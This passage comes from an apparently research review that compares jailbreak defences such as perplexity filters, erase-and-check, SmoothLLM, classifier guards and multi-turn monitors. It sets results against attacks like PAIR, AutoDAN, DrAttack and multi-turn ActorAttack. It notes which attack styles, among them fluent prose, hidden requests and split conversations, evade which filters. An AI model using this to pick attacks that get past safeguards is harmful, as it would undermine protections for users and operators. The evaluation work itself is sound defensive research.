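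Other researchers got similar results. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of defences on Llama 3, reports that a perplexity filter let through every prompt from the eight attacks other than GCG. Lin and colleagues found that their filter made no difference to AutoDAN-Turbo on any of four chatbots and reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 98% to 96%.

PAIR's attacks on GPT-3.5 are a partial exception. A perplexity filter reduced their success rate from 56% to 42% in Lin and colleagues' test, and from 76% to 15% in an earlier test by Robey and colleagues. On GPT-4, the filter in the earlier test reduced the success rate only from 50% to 43%. Prompts that a language model writes may sometimes be unusual enough to detect, but defenders can't rely on this.

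### Better results on PAIR and AutoDAN

Pratap and colleagues describe PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG as attacks that usually put their harmful content in a short, unusual-looking suffix. This is wrong for PAIR, which writes fluent scenarios. Earlier papers that tested these defences against PAIR had therefore already tested them on prose, often with much better results.

Erase-and-check did surprisingly well in Lin and colleagues' tests from May 2026. The last two columns show how often the chatbot followed harmless instructions.

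| Chatbot | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, erase-and-check | AutoDAN-Turbo, no defence | AutoDAN-Turbo, erase-and-check | Instructions followed, no defence | Instructions followed, erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 6% | 80% | 37% | 38.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 2% | 31% | 14% | 36.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 6% | 60% | 34% | 61.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 8% | 64% | 40% | 63.2% | 47.2% |

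The guarantee can't explain these results, because the attacks don't consist of a plain request and a short suffix. A more likely explanation is that erase-and-check gave a strict filter many chances to flag each prompt.

The lower score on harmless instructions fits this explanation. Erase-and-check either blocks a prompt or passes it unchanged, so it can lower this score only by blocking harmless instructions. The figures imply that it blocked about half of the instructions that Vicuna would otherwise have followed, and about a quarter of those that GPT-3.5 would have. In the audit, the filter flagged only 16% of the jailbreaks, so either it was probably far less strict there or the prompts were much harder to judge.

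Ji and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2024. When attacks weren't adapted to the defence, erase-and-check reduced their success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 10% for PAIR and 2% for AutoDAN. But the chatbot followed 22.9% of harmless instructions, down from 46.8%. When the attacks could revise their prompts in response to the defence, PAIR succeeded 28% of the time and AutoDAN 60%.

Several differences could explain why the audit's results are worse. PAIR prompts are often a few sentences that state the harmful request openly, while the audit's prompts averaged about 400 tokens. Ji and colleagues also started with prompts that had already succeeded. Some of those would probably fail on a second try even without a defence, which makes any defence look better. The audit's settings for Semantic Smoothing list seven copies but no trained policy for choosing the rewrites, and that policy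 had made a large difference in the 2024 tests.

Both papers that report good results for erase-and-check propose rival defences, so the researchers had no reason to exaggerate its performance. But they might not have tuned it to avoid false alarms, and a less strict filter could have given a better balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

### Independent tests on single prompts

*SoK* tests SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter alongside newer filters that classify prompts by meaning. The GuardReasoner filter reasons about a prompt before labelling it. The attacks in the table include 1,000 jailbreaks shared online and LLM-Fuzzer, which automatically varies existing jailbreaks. DrAttack hides a harmful request inside innocent-looking text.

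| Attack on Llama 3 | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 13% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Prompts shared online | 7.8% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| TAP | 13% | 14% | 14% | 3% | 3% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49% | 48% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| DrAttack | 10% | 10% | 15% | 8% | 8% |

SmoothLLM stopped most GCG attacks but none of the prose attacks. The increase from 7.8% to 11.5% with SmoothLLM on shared prompts is better evidence of harm than the audit's result for Phi-4, because it comes from 1,000 prompts (p is about 0.005 in an unpaired test). Two separate groups have found that random typos can help handwritten jailbreaks, but neither has shown why.

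The filters that classify prompts by meaning did far better, except on DrAttack. But they flagged harmless prompts comparatively often. The test also didn't measure how they perform on long documents, where WildGuard in particular does badly.

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested another defence based on meaning, which compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and with summaries of attack strategies from research papers. If the prompt passes, the defence compares the chatbot's answer with typical answers to successful jailbreaks. The table shows the share of attacks that each defence detected from the prompt or the answer. PromptGuard checks only prompts. The AutoDAN, TAP and PAIR results are for attacks on Vicuna.

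| Attack | PromptGuard | Llama Guard 4 | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak prompts | 43.8% | 54.0% | 87.5% |
| AIM, a fixed role-play template | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 72.5% | 100% |
| TAP | 33.1% | 55.6% | 82.5% |
| PAIR | 33.1% | 61.9% | 76.9% |

The perfect score on AIM mostly shows that the defence can recognise a template that has circulated for years. TAP and PAIR write new prompts for each request, so the results on them better indicate how the defence would handle unfamiliar text. In another experiment, the defence started with no stored examples and detected 3.3% of attacks. After it had processed an average of 90 attack prompts and stored the ones it missed, it detected 80%.

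Chang and colleagues included 1,000 harmless prompts but combined the results into an F1 score. The scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 2% for GuardrailAgent and below 1% for Llama Guard 4. But only 100 of the harmless prompts were role-plays, the kind that a comparison with known jailbreaks is most likely to flag by mistake.

### Requests spread over several turns

An attacker can also split a request into several innocent-seeming questions. The harmful purpose is clear only from the conversation as a whole, so deleting or rewording part of the latest message won't reveal it.

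Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor designed for this problem on 1,000 four-turn conversations per model. The monitor adds up evidence of harm after each turn and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The attacks succeeded in 42.10% of conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.11% of those. DeepSeek had refused every attack made in a single prompt, with no defence in place, but the four-turn attacks succeeded against it 75.7% of the time.

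This test differed from the single-prompt ones and had no undefended run, so it doesn't show whether the monitor reduced the attacks' success rate. The researchers also had to choose their own rule for adding up the evidence, because the original design doesn't specify one. They counted an alarm as false if the attack failed, even though the conversation was still an attack, so an alarm that stopped an attack in time would have counted as false.

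*SoK* does include undefended results for attacks over several turns. ActorAttack, which uses conversations written in advance, succeeded against Llama 3 in 22.7% of cases without a defence and 10.7% with the best filter. SmoothLLM raised the rate to 89.3%. That increase is so large that it may partly reflect how the researchers applied a defence for single prompts to a conversation. X-Teaming, which revises its messages in response to the chatbot, succeeded 91% of the time without a defence. Its success rate was 95% or 96% with three filters that read the whole conversation, and 64% with Gradient Cuff, the most effective defence.
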